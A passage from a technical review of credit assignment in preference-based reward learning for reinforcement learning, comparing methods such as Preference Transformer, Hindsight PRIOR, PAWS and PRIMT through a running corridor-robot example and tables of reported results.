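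Larger reward models didn't reliably help. Performance improved steadily with model size only on Feeding with the largest dataset, and larger models did worse on the small datasets. To find out why, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions while ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. A larger model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training comparisons (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the states that the trained agent visited (0.71 against 0.60).

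The same pattern appeared when the researchers added errors to the script's answers. The reward models stayed highly accurate on held-out comparisons while the agents' performance collapsed, and some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. An engineer who selects a reward model by its held-out accuracy may therefore pick the worse one. The held-out trajectories come from the same source as the training data, whereas the agent seeks out whatever behaviour the learned reward scores highest.

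### Which of these failures come from credit assignment

Some of these failures would probably remain if the script labelled every step. Hardly any recorded trajectory had a spoon behind the head, so even the true step rewards would give little information about that position. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), which calls causal confusion in reward learning *reward confusion*, cites a related case from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Those agents train on the true reward, so better credit assignment could not have helped them.

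For the spinning arm, by contrast, step labels would show that a fast step earns no more than a slow one at the same distance from the target and with the same force. A comparison of whole trajectories hides this, because the better trajectory may contain both more speed and more success. Training another reward model on the true step rewards of the same trajectories would show how much of the failure comes from the lack of step labels and how much from states missing from the data.

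In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by contrast, the learned reward improved with more data. With 780 comparisons, it again scored a poor policy above a good one. With 7,140 it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good one clearly higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a feature the model received directly. The agent trained with the largest dataset still did badly, but this time because of the reinforcement learning rather than the learned reward.

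Two attempted remedies failed. A penalty for leaving the states in the training data made behaviour worse, because the agent also found ways to exploit the penalty. In a preliminary test of the second remedy, the script judged new trajectories from the latest agent over 50 rounds. This feedback should supply the missing counterexamples, but behaviour remained poor. One possible reason is that the new trajectories were added to a large set of old ones; in the corridor example, a rare counterexample corrected the reward only late in training.

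### Rewards that hardly vary within a segment

A reward model can also fail to distinguish between steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports this for box-close and for a task in which a robot arm unplugs a peg. More than 40% of the steps in the peg task have a true reward below 0.05, but the standard reward model gave most steps between 0.4 and 0.5.

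This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Suppose the preferred clip should score 3 points more than the other and each has 25 steps. The model can put all 3 points on the step that mattered or add 0.12 to every step, and the loss is identical. Training tends towards the second solution because the loss gradient is the same for every step's reward within a clip, and because a neural network tends to give neighbouring states similar rewards.

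Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, observed nearly flat rewards in HalfCheetah with labels from crowdsourced workers, so the problem isn't specific to scripted labels. They also found that stretching the rewards to enlarge their differences magnifies the errors. As a compromise, they train several reward models, rescale the output of each and average the results. Without the rescaling, the average score on nine locomotion datasets fell only from 82.9 to 80.3. In principle, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so flat rewards do harm mainly when the remaining differences are wrong or too small for the agent to learn from.

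### A demonstration as a guide to the important steps

If flat rewards arise because every step gets an equal push, then unequal pushes in the right places should help. *Search-Based Preference Weighting*, the method in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tests this idea with the help of one expert demonstration. For each step in a labelled segment, a program searches the demonstration for the most similar combination of state and action and records the distance d to it. The weight of step t is

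w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / (sum of exp(−d / τ) over all steps in the segment),

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. The weighted sum of step rewards then replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. With τ = 0.7, the best value in the paper's tests, three steps at distances 0.1, 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. The push on each step's reward is now multiplied by its weight, so the first step gets about fifteen times the push of the last.

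In the corridor, suppose the demonstration shows a robot reaching the star without passing close to anyone. When the person prefers A to B, most of the credit goes to the star, because the close pass resembles nothing in the demonstration. The close pass's small weight in A protects it from false credit, but also means that its reward falls only slightly when the person prefers C to A. The method seems better suited to finding the steps that lead to success than to learning how bad a mistake is.

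The researchers tested the method on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 100 or 200 comparisons. They also gave the same demonstration to methods that use it in other ways. Averaging the paper's results over the eight tasks gives the following success rates with 200 comparisons:

| Use of the demonstration | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (standard reward model) | 42% |
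| Train the policy to imitate it first | 41% |
| Train the reward model on it first | 31% |
| Create extra comparisons from it | 45% |
| Weight the steps by similarity to it | 69% |

The gain therefore doesn't come merely from having a demonstration, and it varies widely across tasks. Success rose from 2% to 41% in box-close and from 23% to 75% in sweep, but only from 44% to 48% in dial-turn. Setting all the weights equal, which turns the method back into the standard one, clearly reduced success. With 200 human labels on two tasks, the method reached 56% and 70% success, compared with 19% and 40% for the better of the two alternatives.

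These results support the diagnosis, with some qualifications. In a variant tested on three tasks, the researchers used the same weights in a second loss that trained the model how to divide each segment's total among its steps. It did much worse than the weighted sum (37% against 75% in sweep). They suspect that the two losses conflicted, but the result means that knowing which steps resemble the expert's isn't enough. A method that uses no demonstration and learns from ranked lists of segments averaged 56%, so extracting more from whole-segment judgements also helps a good deal.

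The evidence that the learned rewards improved is weaker. In the peg task, the researchers compared the distributions of learned and true rewards using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 for the weighted one. But this measure depends on how many steps have high rewards, not on which steps have them, so shuffling the rewards among the steps would leave it unchanged. Plots of individual segments show high rewards in about the right places, but they cover only a few examples. A sharper test of the diagnosis would shuffle the weights within each segment before training. If success stayed high, the benefit would come from having unequal weights, regardless of which steps received the larger ones.

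### Trained on sums, used on single steps

A reward model can give the right total for every segment it has seen and still give the wrong reward for individual steps. Reinforcement learning uses the model's reward for each state and action, not the segment's total. Errors that cancel in the total, like those in the corridor's even split between the star and the close pass, therefore affect training once the agent receives either reward without the other.

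Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch between training and use is a main cause of poor credit assignment. Their method learns an advantage for each step from comparisons of segments, in the usual way, but then uses only the sum A(segment) to train the policy. The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, and maximises

sum over segments of exp(A(segment) / λ) × (sum of log π(action | state) over the steps in that segment),

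where π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. Every step in a segment gets the same weight. With λ = 1, the agent imitates a segment that scores 3 about twenty times as strongly as one that scores 0. A small λ makes the agent copy only a few top segments, and a large one makes it copy everything. The researchers set λ so that the weights are equivalent to using about 10% of the segments in the Meta-World tests.

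To test the argument, they compared this method with one that uses the same kind of learned advantage but weights each step by its own score. A script labelled segments of 64 steps according to how likely the best available policy was to take the recorded actions, which for that kind of policy corresponds to summing advantages. The table shows average success on ten Meta-World tasks for two types of network:

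| Comparisons | Segment weights (simple network / transformer) | Step weights (simple network / transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% / 52% | 40% / 44% |
| 500 | 78% / 78% | 67% / 63% |

Imitating all the recorded actions equally, without using the comparisons, gave 46% with the smaller dataset, so using the step scores with 50 comparisons made the results worse.

In another test, the researchers trained the advantage model once on 64-step segments and then used it to weight shorter pieces. Success fell from 78% for 64 steps to 76% for 32, 70% for 16 and 64% for 8, close to the 63% for single steps. The advantage model was the same each time, so the drop came from how the policy training used it.

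The result is harder to interpret because each segment came from one of four policies, ranging from poor to expert, so its steps were mostly of similar quality. This makes a segment's total score an indicator of which policy produced it. If the errors in the step scores are independent, summing 64 scores gives a signal-to-noise ratio eight times that of a single step. Segment weights would therefore do better in these tests even if the mismatch between training and use played no special part.

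Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective when a segment mixes good and bad actions, and expect step weights to do better when quality varies at random from one action to the next. Credit assignment matters most in these cases. The method limits the damage from unreliable step scores but doesn't identify the bad step, so in the corridor it would imitate the close pass in clip A as strongly as the star. It can avoid the flaw only if the data also contain clips like C and the model scores them higher.

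Ten people also provided 50 comparisons each on two tasks. On opening a door, the two versions of the method succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. On pressing a button, they succeeded 57% and 56% of the time, compared with 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Joining pieces of different trajectories

An error in a step reward can also mislead an agent that learns from a fixed dataset by *stitching*, or joining the beginning of one recorded trajectory to the end of another. Stitching is normally an advantage because the combined path can be better than any in the data, but it also separates errors that cancelled out within the original trajectories.

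Tu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small example. An agent starts in state 1 or 2, moves to state 3 or 4 and finishes in state 5 or 6. The dataset contains the paths 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6. The best path from state 1 is 1–3–5. The true reward for moving from 4 to 5 is 2, but the learned reward is 3. This makes the path 1–4–5, which is not in the dataset, look better than 1–3–5, so the agent takes it.

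The comparisons in the example might not expose such an error. Suppose the model moves one point from the step 2–4 to the step 4–5. The total for 2–4–5 stays the same. The total for 2–4–6 falls by one, but that path had already lost its only comparison. The model still predicts every recorded preference correctly, while the stitched path gains a point. With enough repeated, noisy judgements, we could tell from how often each path is chosen that 2–4–6 scores too low, in line with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. A few hundred or a few thousand comparisons spread over many trajectories may not be enough to show this.

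The proposed remedy starts by training the policy to predict the actions in recorded trajectories, given the total reward that followed. This keeps the agent close to complete paths with high totals. As training proceeds, more weight shifts to a second objective that favours actions with a high estimated future reward, which allows some stitching. Tu and colleagues trained the reward models on 2,000 human comparisons per dataset. On the nine locomotion datasets, the combined method scored 82.9 on average, compared with 73.3 for a standard method that stitches freely and 67.5 for one based only on recorded trajectories. Keeping the second objective's weight constant reduced the combined method's average to 79.6.

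The combination clearly works better than either part, but this is only indirect evidence about stitching errors. The scores don't measure how often the agents took a falsely attractive path, and combining two ways of learning a policy might help for other reasons. The choice of tasks also matters, because earlier work found that agents can reach high scores on D4RL, the collection these locomotion datasets come from, even with incorrect rewards. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids D4RL for this reason.

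### Noise from comparing whole trajectories

In the experiments of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a script compared whole trajectories, and performance often swung up and down as new comparisons arrived. The tasks included setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes in a grid. The researchers hypothesize that the difficulty of assigning credit over full trajectories causes this noise, but other causes are possible. The script's answers contained random errors, each round trained a new policy, and the researchers note that a small change in reward can greatly change a policy's performance. Repeating the experiments with short segments would test the hypothesis. The researchers avoided segments because people's judgements of them fit regret better than summed reward, and regret took too much computation in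 these tasks. Over whole trajectories with the same start and end, the two measures agree if chance plays no part.

The problem is clearest in the tomato task, where an agent earns true reward only the first time it visits each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, a standard reward model had learned to reward every visit, and the agent stayed at a single tomato. In trajectories with more visits, the agent had usually watered more tomatoes, so the comparisons did not distinguish first visits from repeat visits.

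The paper's own method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, learns a correction to a human-written reward function. It collects comparisons between the current agent and a reference policy, which in the tomato task waters only some of the tomatoes. The script usually preferred the reference policy's trajectories. Because the standard loss pushes equally on every step, training with it raised the reward for everything the reference policy did. The agent copied that policy's route and never explored the other tomatoes.

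Two extra terms in the loss prevent this. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the first term keeps the correction close to zero for both trajectories. If the written reward ranks the pair wrongly, the second term keeps the correction close to zero for the preferred trajectory, so the model has to lower the score of the rejected one. Performance was higher and much more stable with these terms in all four tasks.

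In the corridor, suppose an engineer writes a reward of +5 for the star and forgets about close passes. The written reward already ranks A above B, so that comparison gives the close pass hardly any reward. It scores C and A equally, so the preference for C requires a correction. Both trajectories contain the star, so the star's correction stays near zero and the penalty falls on the close pass. Somebody still has to compare C with A, but until then the method leaves the close pass at about zero instead of rewarding it.

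## Methods that infer the important steps from the comparisons alone

A demonstration or a hand-written reward function can guide a learner to the steps that deserve credit, but somebody has to supply it. Other methods need only the usual comparisons. Many ways of dividing credit among the steps fit those comparisons equally well, so these methods change the reward model or its loss to make training favour one of them. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about which steps tend to matter, and the comparisons are often not enough to test that assumption.

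### One total, several divisions

In a four-step version of clip A, the robot drives into the corridor, passes close to a person, drives on and reaches the star. In clip B, it waits at the door for four steps. The person comparing the clips prefers A. Suppose the trained model predicts a return of 3 for A and 0 for B, which gives that choice a probability of 95%.

An equal split of the 3 points gives each step 0.75. An importance-weighted split multiplies the 3 points by each step's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 give most of the credit to the star, and swapping the 0.2 and the 0.6 gives most of it to the close pass.

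| Step in clip A | Equal split | Most weight on the star | Most weight on the close pass | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives in | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Close pass | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −2 |
| Drives on | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Star | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Total for A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of preferring A to B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Total for C | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 5 |

Every column gives A the same total, so comparing A with B can't separate the columns. The columns differ on clip C, in which the robot drives for three steps and reaches the star without a close pass. The person prefers C to A, but the equal split predicts a tie and both weighted splits favour A, even the one that gives the star the most credit.

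The weighted splits fail because the weights are never negative, so dividing a positive total can't give any step a negative reward. The close pass therefore earns 0.6, twice as much as ordinary driving. Adding a constant to every reward could make all the true rewards positive, but then the close pass would need the smallest weight in the clip, even though it is one of the two events the person cared about. An importance weight measures how much a step mattered, but a learner also needs to know whether the step was good or bad.

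### Rewards that depend on history

Sometimes a reward model divides credit badly because it lacks information the judge had. In the tomato task, only the first visit to each tomato earned a reward, so a model that scores each step on its own can't get the rewards right without a record of earlier visits. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) adds a memory to the reward model.

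In multiple instance learning, each label belongs to a "bag" of items, and a program must infer the labels of the items inside. Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag, its steps as the items and its total return as the label. A recurrent network reads the steps in order and updates a memory h after each one. The reward for a step is then R(state, action, h), and training minimises the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the label. This assumes that the same rules for updating memory and assigning reward hold for every trajectory.

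A script generated the labels as numbers, which carry more information than comparisons. In one of the five test tasks, an agent earned rewards in a treasure zone only after it had collected a key elsewhere, and the reward model received only the agent's position as input. The table compares a model without memory to two kinds of recurrent model. The first predicts a running total and uses the change in that total at each step as the step's reward. The second predicts each step's reward directly, and the version shown also receives the current step as an input separate from its memory.

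| Reward model | Squared error in totals | Squared error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts running totals | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts step rewards | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The running-total model predicted the labels best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the model without memory. In a simpler test with a dial, the model with the best totals again didn't have the best step rewards.

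Memory also increases the number of ways to divide the return among the steps. If trajectories have a fixed length, a model could fit every label perfectly by keeping a running total, assigning zero reward until the last step, and assigning the whole return there. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers, which they knew was enough for their tasks, but an engineer working with human judgements wouldn't know how much memory to allow.

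The approach did work well for training agents. The researchers gave each agent the model's memory along with the usual state, because an agent needs to know whether it has the key to plan around it. Agents trained with the best reward model came closest to the performance of agents trained with the true rewards and true hidden information, and did better than them on two tasks. The model also tolerated labeling errors. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels between trajectories before it did as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels.

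### Weights learned together with the rewards

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learn from comparisons and add importance weights to the memory. They replace the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula with

score of a clip = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The reward r for a step depends on that step and the ones before it, while its weight w depends on the entire clip. Both come from a transformer, a network that uses *attention* to decide how much each part of a sequence contributes to its output. The weight of a step is the average share of attention it receives. Training still minimises the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons.

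The method assumes that a few moments determine which clip a person prefers, much as the peak-end rule predicts, and that the network will learn to identify those moments because doing so improves its predictions. Unlike dividing a positive total among the steps, the formula can represent a bad step in a preferred clip, because a step can have a negative reward and a large weight.

Each weight multiplies the push on its step, as the weights from a demonstration did, but here the network has to learn the weights from the same comparisons. In a simplified version with one attention score u per step and w proportional to exp(u), the clip's score changes with u at the rate

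w × (r − score of the clip).

For the preferred clip, training therefore shifts attention towards steps whose reward is already above the clip's score. It then raises the rewards of those steps more strongly, which shifts still more attention to them. If the close pass in clip A happens to start with a slightly higher reward than the star, this loop can give the pass most of the credit. Comparing C with A could correct that, but it would also correct the standard model.

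The rewards are also ambiguous, because the comparisons depend only on the product of weight and reward. A step that contributes 1.8 to a clip's score might have a weight of 0.6 and a reward of 3, or a weight of 0.2 and a reward of 9. Kim and colleagues discard the weights after training and give the agent only the rewards, so the agent could receive either 3 or 9 for the same step from two models that predict every comparison equally well. They suggest that future work use the weights in policy training.

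The 2023 results looked strong. The researchers themselves supplied between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each dataset. Average scores over four datasets in each group were:

| Tasks | Standard reward model | Memory without weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

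The model with memory but no weights was a recurrent network adapted from the work of Early and colleagues. It differs from the Preference Transformer in the type of network as well as the weights, so the table doesn't show how much the weights contributed. In the most striking demonstration, a one-legged robot learned double backflips from 300 comparisons, while a memoryless reward failed. That doesn't show the weights' contribution either, because counting rotations requires memory but not importance weights.

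Plots of two clips from the maze give more direct evidence for the weights. The weights spike when the robot turns towards the goal in one clip and when it flips over in the other. Both are sensible moments to weight heavily, but the plots can't show whether they decided the researchers' choices. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that weights learned only from trajectory labels are hard to interpret. In its plot of a box-closing clip, the Preference Transformer's rewards vary more than the standard model's nearly flat ones but still differ substantially from the true rewards.

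Scripted labels would allow a sharper test. A script that adds up rewards weights every step equally, so equal weights would be enough to explain its choices, and a spike in the weights would have to come from the network or its training. Kim and colleagues also trained on scripted labels, but they report the agents' performance, which doesn't test the weights.

### Importance borrowed from prediction

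Another method takes the weights from a separate network that is not trained on the comparisons. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train a transformer on the agent's own experience to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. They feed each compared clip through this *world model* and record how much attention each step receives. They assume that the steps most useful for predicting what comes next are also those a judge attends to.

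The method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds a second term to the usual loss. If G is the clip's predicted return and α the share of attention a step receives, the target reward for that step is α × G. The full loss is

cross-entropy loss + λ × average of (step reward − α × G)²,

where λ sets the strength of the second term. This term is zero when the learned rewards follow the importance-weighted split exactly.

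In the four-step example, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 give targets of 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 1.8. The average squared difference from these targets is 0.38 for the equal split but 4.3 for the true rewards of 0, −2, 0 and 5. The added term therefore favours the equal split over the true rewards, even though the weights correctly give the star the most importance. The cross-entropy term can counteract this only if other comparisons show that the close pass lowers the total reward.

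Scripted labellers supplied all the comparisons in the main tests. The scores below are average performance during training, relative to that of an agent trained on the true reward. Hindsight PRIOR extends PEBBLE.

| Tasks | PEBBLE | Best of three other extensions | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six robot-arm tasks | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Three locomotion tasks | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The controls help explain the gain. Replacing the attention weights with an equal split performed about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, so a second loss term isn't enough by itself. Teaching the reward model about the environment's dynamics in another way helped, but less than the attention weights did. Sharpening the weights to move them further from an equal split made no difference. When λ was so large that the comparisons had almost no influence, the agent learned nothing useful.

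The weights may have produced the gain because they happened to be larger where the true rewards were larger, or because they made the learned reward easier to train on. They can't have produced it by matching what a judge noticed, because the scripted labeller just added up all the rewards.

### When the predictable step is not the one that mattered

A step can be important for prediction without being important to the judge, and vice versa. In the corridor, the robot's turn at the door largely determines where it will be a few seconds later, so attending to that turn helps a world model make predictions. Brushing against somebody's elbow may not change the robot's path at all, so a model trained to predict that path could ignore the contact, even if it was the only thing the judge objected to.

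Verma and Metcalf acknowledge this limitation. They expect attention to pick out critical events that summarise a trajectory, but not to match a person's reward function, and they note that different people may find different states important. In their example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the world model attends to the point from which the character jumps towards a rope. That point helps to predict the landing, but a judge might care only about whether the character catches the rope.

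It is also unclear what the attention measures in the robot tasks. The researchers gave the world model the simulator's internal state, including detailed measurements of the robot and objects. If that state is complete, the latest state and action are enough to predict the next state. The model may still attend to earlier steps, but it doesn't need them to predict accurately, so the attention doesn't necessarily identify the steps that caused the result.

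As with the star and the close pass, only comparisons that separate the turn from the contact can show which one is important, and the standard model can learn from those comparisons too. An assumption about which steps are important is most useful when such comparisons are rare, but the engineer then has little data to test it.

### Credit that depends on what happened next

A reward model can also give credit to a decision that merely turned out well. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a reward that depends on what happens after the decision. The method needs a set of labelled comparisons and a larger set of unlabelled trajectories.

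During reward learning, the model scores each step using its state, its action and a summary of the next few steps, then adds up the scores and uses the standard cross-entropy loss. A separate network, trained on the unlabelled trajectories, produces the summaries and learns which futures tend to follow each action. The agent's reward for an action is the average score across 20 sampled futures.

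The researchers demonstrate the idea with a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. A safe action always leads to a neutral state and is the better choice. In the dataset's four comparisons, the good state is preferred to the neutral state twice and to the bad state once, and the neutral state is preferred to the bad state once. The gamble appears five times and leads to the good state three times, so the comparisons make it look much more likely to succeed than it is.

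Suppose the learned score for gambling is 2 when the good state follows and −2 when the bad state follows. Averaging over the futures in the comparisons gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4, while averaging over the real chances gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.6. The safe action scores 0, so only the second average correctly ranks it above gambling.

The researchers trained each model 500 times, and both predicted all four comparisons correctly in every run. However, the standard model overrated the gamble in almost half the runs, while the new model consistently gave the safe action the higher reward. An agent trained with the standard model might still have learned to choose the safe action, since it would also have received the low reward in the bad state.

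The method assumes that the unlabelled data fairly represent what follows each action, but the data also reflect the habits of the agent that produced them. If an action creates an opportunity that this agent usually wasted, the action's average reward may be low, even though a better agent would use the opportunity. The method also can't separate the close pass from the star if the star always follows the pass, because every sampled future would then include the star.

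On four hopping and walking datasets with human comparisons, the method averaged 90, compared with 78 for the standard reward model, 81 for the Preference Transformer and 100 for the true reward. The largest gain came in a task where a robot hand turns a pen, using recordings of human demonstrations. The method scored 71, against 14 for the standard model and 11 for the Preference Transformer. However, imitating the preferred clips scored 36 on this task and 31 on a related pen dataset, where the new method scored 33. Summarising more of the future generally helped up to a point, after which performance fluctuated or fell.

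### Later tests of the learned weights

The reruns by Gao and colleagues also changed the picture for the Preference Transformer. They used the same hopping and walking datasets and the same human comparisons as the 2023 study, but its large advantage over the standard model almost disappeared. In later robot-arm tests, it did worse than the standard model:

| Test | Comparisons per task | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer |
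|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, hopping and walking | 100 or 500, human | 62 | 84 |
| Gao and colleagues, same data | 100 or 500, human | 78 | 81 |
| *Search-Based Credit Assignment*, eight arm tasks | 100 | 45% | 34% |
| *Search-Based Credit Assignment*, eight arm tasks | 200 | 42% | 39% |

The first two rows give normalised scores, and the others give success rates. In the second row, each model scored higher on two of the four datasets, and the standard deviation on a single dataset was as high as 28 points, so the average difference of 3 points means little. In the arm tests with 100 comparisons, the Preference Transformer scored below the standard model on seven of the eight tasks, though some of the gaps were well within the variation between runs. The paper suggests that the larger network's complexity hurt its performance.

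With a different implementation, the standard model's score on one hopping dataset rose from 12 in 2023 to 64 in the rerun. For the hopping and walking tasks, Gao and colleagues kept all the learned rewards from becoming negative. Runs in these tasks end when the robot falls, so an agent with negative rewards can benefit from falling early. Without this change, performance dropped severely on some tasks. At least part of the original gap may therefore have come from the constant-shift problem and other design choices rather than from finding the important steps.

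Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, question the need for large transformer reward models. Their method expresses a step's reward as the difference between the value of taking an action and the discounted value of the next state. It fits those values directly to the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model. Their reported scores average 79 on the four hopping and walking datasets, close to the Preference Transformer's 84. But this result didn't hold up well either. The rerun averaged 68, and in the later arm tests the method succeeded only 24% of the time with 100 comparisons and 29% with 200, well below the standard model.

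There is less later evidence about Hindsight PRIOR. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared Hindsight PRIOR's second loss term with a weighted sum, using weights from a demonstration for both, and the loss term did much worse. On the same three arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR barely improved on the standard model, with an average success rate of 36% against 32% for 200 comparisons and no gain for 100. These tests used fixed datasets, whereas Verma and Metcalf's agents collected new experience as they learned, so the method might have done better in its original setting.

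The reruns support using history and likely futures more clearly than they support learned importance weights. A judge who watches a clip sees the order of events, and unlabelled data contain information about chance. Attention weights add no comparable information about the judge.

### Edited trajectories as extra evidence

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds comparisons that the original data lack. It replaces the human judge with GPT-4o, which compares trajectories using text descriptions and images. The method therefore needs no human judgments, but it relies on a great deal of outside knowledge.

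Once the system has a clear preference between two trajectories, the language model picks a step as responsible for that preference. It then makes the preferred trajectory worse with a small change at that step, such as closing a robot's gripper later. The rest stays the same, apart from some smoothing of the neighbouring steps. The language model then compares the two versions, and the system keeps the pair only if the model rates the original higher.

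Let r be the reward for a step in the original and r′ the reward for the matching step in the edited version. The extra loss adds up

- log(1 + exp(r′ − r)) over the edited steps
- (r − r′)² over all the other steps.

The first part raises the original step's reward and lowers the edited step's reward, without affecting the rest of the trajectory. The second part keeps rewards equal at the other steps in both versions. An unedited step that is identical in both versions already gets the same reward, so the second part has an effect only where the smoothing changed something. The method assumes that the edited step caused the change in preference.

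In the corridor, the system might edit clip A so that the robot stops just short of the star. Both versions would contain the close pass, so only reaching the star would get credit. The earlier data lacked comparisons that separated the two events in this way. But PRIMT only makes preferred trajectories worse. To expose the flaw in clip A directly, it would need to steer the robot around the person and check that the result was better.

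The researchers tested PRIMT on eight simulated locomotion and arm tasks, with five runs of each. It outperformed the other methods that used language or vision models as judges, and was competitive with a standard method whose labels came from the true reward, beating it on two tasks. The researchers also tested versions of PRIMT with parts removed on two tasks. Final performance fell significantly without the edited trajectories, and also when they kept those trajectories but removed the extra loss, so the step-level information seems to have helped beyond the additional comparisons.

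The benefit depends on the quality of the edits. If an edit makes a gripper close late and miss an object, the later steps in which the object rises become impossible, and smoothing a few neighbouring steps won't fix them. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini cut costs by 94% but lowered performance by 16–26%, though some of that loss may have come from worse judgements of whole trajectories. GPT-4o also chooses the responsible step, writes the edit and checks the result. If it wrongly treats speed, and not personal space, as what people care about, it can slow the robot down in the edit, approve the comparison and teach the reward model the same mistake.

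## Studies in which people say which part mattered

People who have just compared two clips usually have some idea why they chose the one they did. In the corridor example, a single remark about the close pass can separate it from the star. Researchers have designed ways to collect this information through marks on a trajectory, written explanations, ticked boxes and physical corrections. Each takes time that the person could have spent on more comparisons.

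### Dividing a trajectory into good and bad parts

In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), a robot shows a person one trajectory at a time. The person marks where the behaviour changes from good to bad or back, then labels each stretch good or bad. Cui and Niekum note that two trajectories with different flaws are hard to compare as wholes.

A "good" label means that every action in the stretch was the best available, and a "bad" label means that none was. For an action a in state s, a candidate reward function gives the labels these probabilities:

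P(good) = exp(α × Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(α × Q(s, b)) over all available actions b)

P(bad) = 1 − P(good).

Here Q(s, a) is the best expected total reward after action a (Q\* in the regret model), and α sets how much the learner relies on the labels.

Suppose the robot in the corridor can either pass close to a person on its way to the star or go round them. These options are worth 3 and 5 under the true rewards, but 3 and 1.5 under the even split, which gives 1.5 points each to the star and the close pass. If α is 1, the probability that the person labels the close pass "bad" is 0.88 under the true rewards and 0.18 under the even split. A single "bad" label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true rewards by almost five.

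To combine many labels, a program starts with random rewards, changes them slightly and works out the best policy for the new rewards. It then keeps or discards the change, depending on how well the new rewards fit the labels. After thousands of repetitions, the collected reward functions show which rewards the labels determine and which remain uncertain.

Like advantages, the labels depend on what else the robot could have done, so the person should label an unavoidable close pass "good". The learner allows for this when it calculates Q. But the person would mislead it by labelling whatever they dislike instead of what the robot should have done differently. The formula also handles ties poorly. Two equally good actions get a probability of at most 0.5 each, so a "good" label favours reward functions with only one best action.

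The robot also chooses which trajectory to show. It takes several reward functions that fit the labels so far and generates the trajectory it would follow under each. For every step of these trajectories, it predicts how likely the person is to answer "good" or "bad" and how much each answer would change its estimate of the reward. It then shows the trajectory with the largest expected change. Cui and Niekum rejected building trajectories one informative action at a time because the robot might oscillate between two spots, which people would struggle to judge.

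They tested the method on 8 × 8 grids with trajectories of eight steps. On average, two marks were enough to supply all eight labels. The method learned much faster per round than one that showed random trajectories. A rival method that asked for the correct action in eight uncertain states did better at first, but the gap closed over later rounds. If marking a boundary takes as much effort as naming one correct action, the method learned more per unit of effort than either alternative.

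That assumption is untested, because a program with the true reward supplied all the labels, and Cui and Niekum left a study with people to future work. They also don't count the time it takes to watch the trajectory. In tests reported in a later paper, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), Cui and Niekum's method took about 866 seconds to choose each query, so a person would wait over 14 minutes between trajectories. The method introduced in the later paper takes about a hundredth of a second. It starts the trajectory where the robot's current policy might lose the most reward, but it learns less from each query.

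### From a sentence to a highlight

People can also explain a comparison in words. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) had already added direct questions about features to comparisons. PREDILECT, Holk and colleagues' method from the corridor example, lets people write freely and uses a language model to identify which features they mean.

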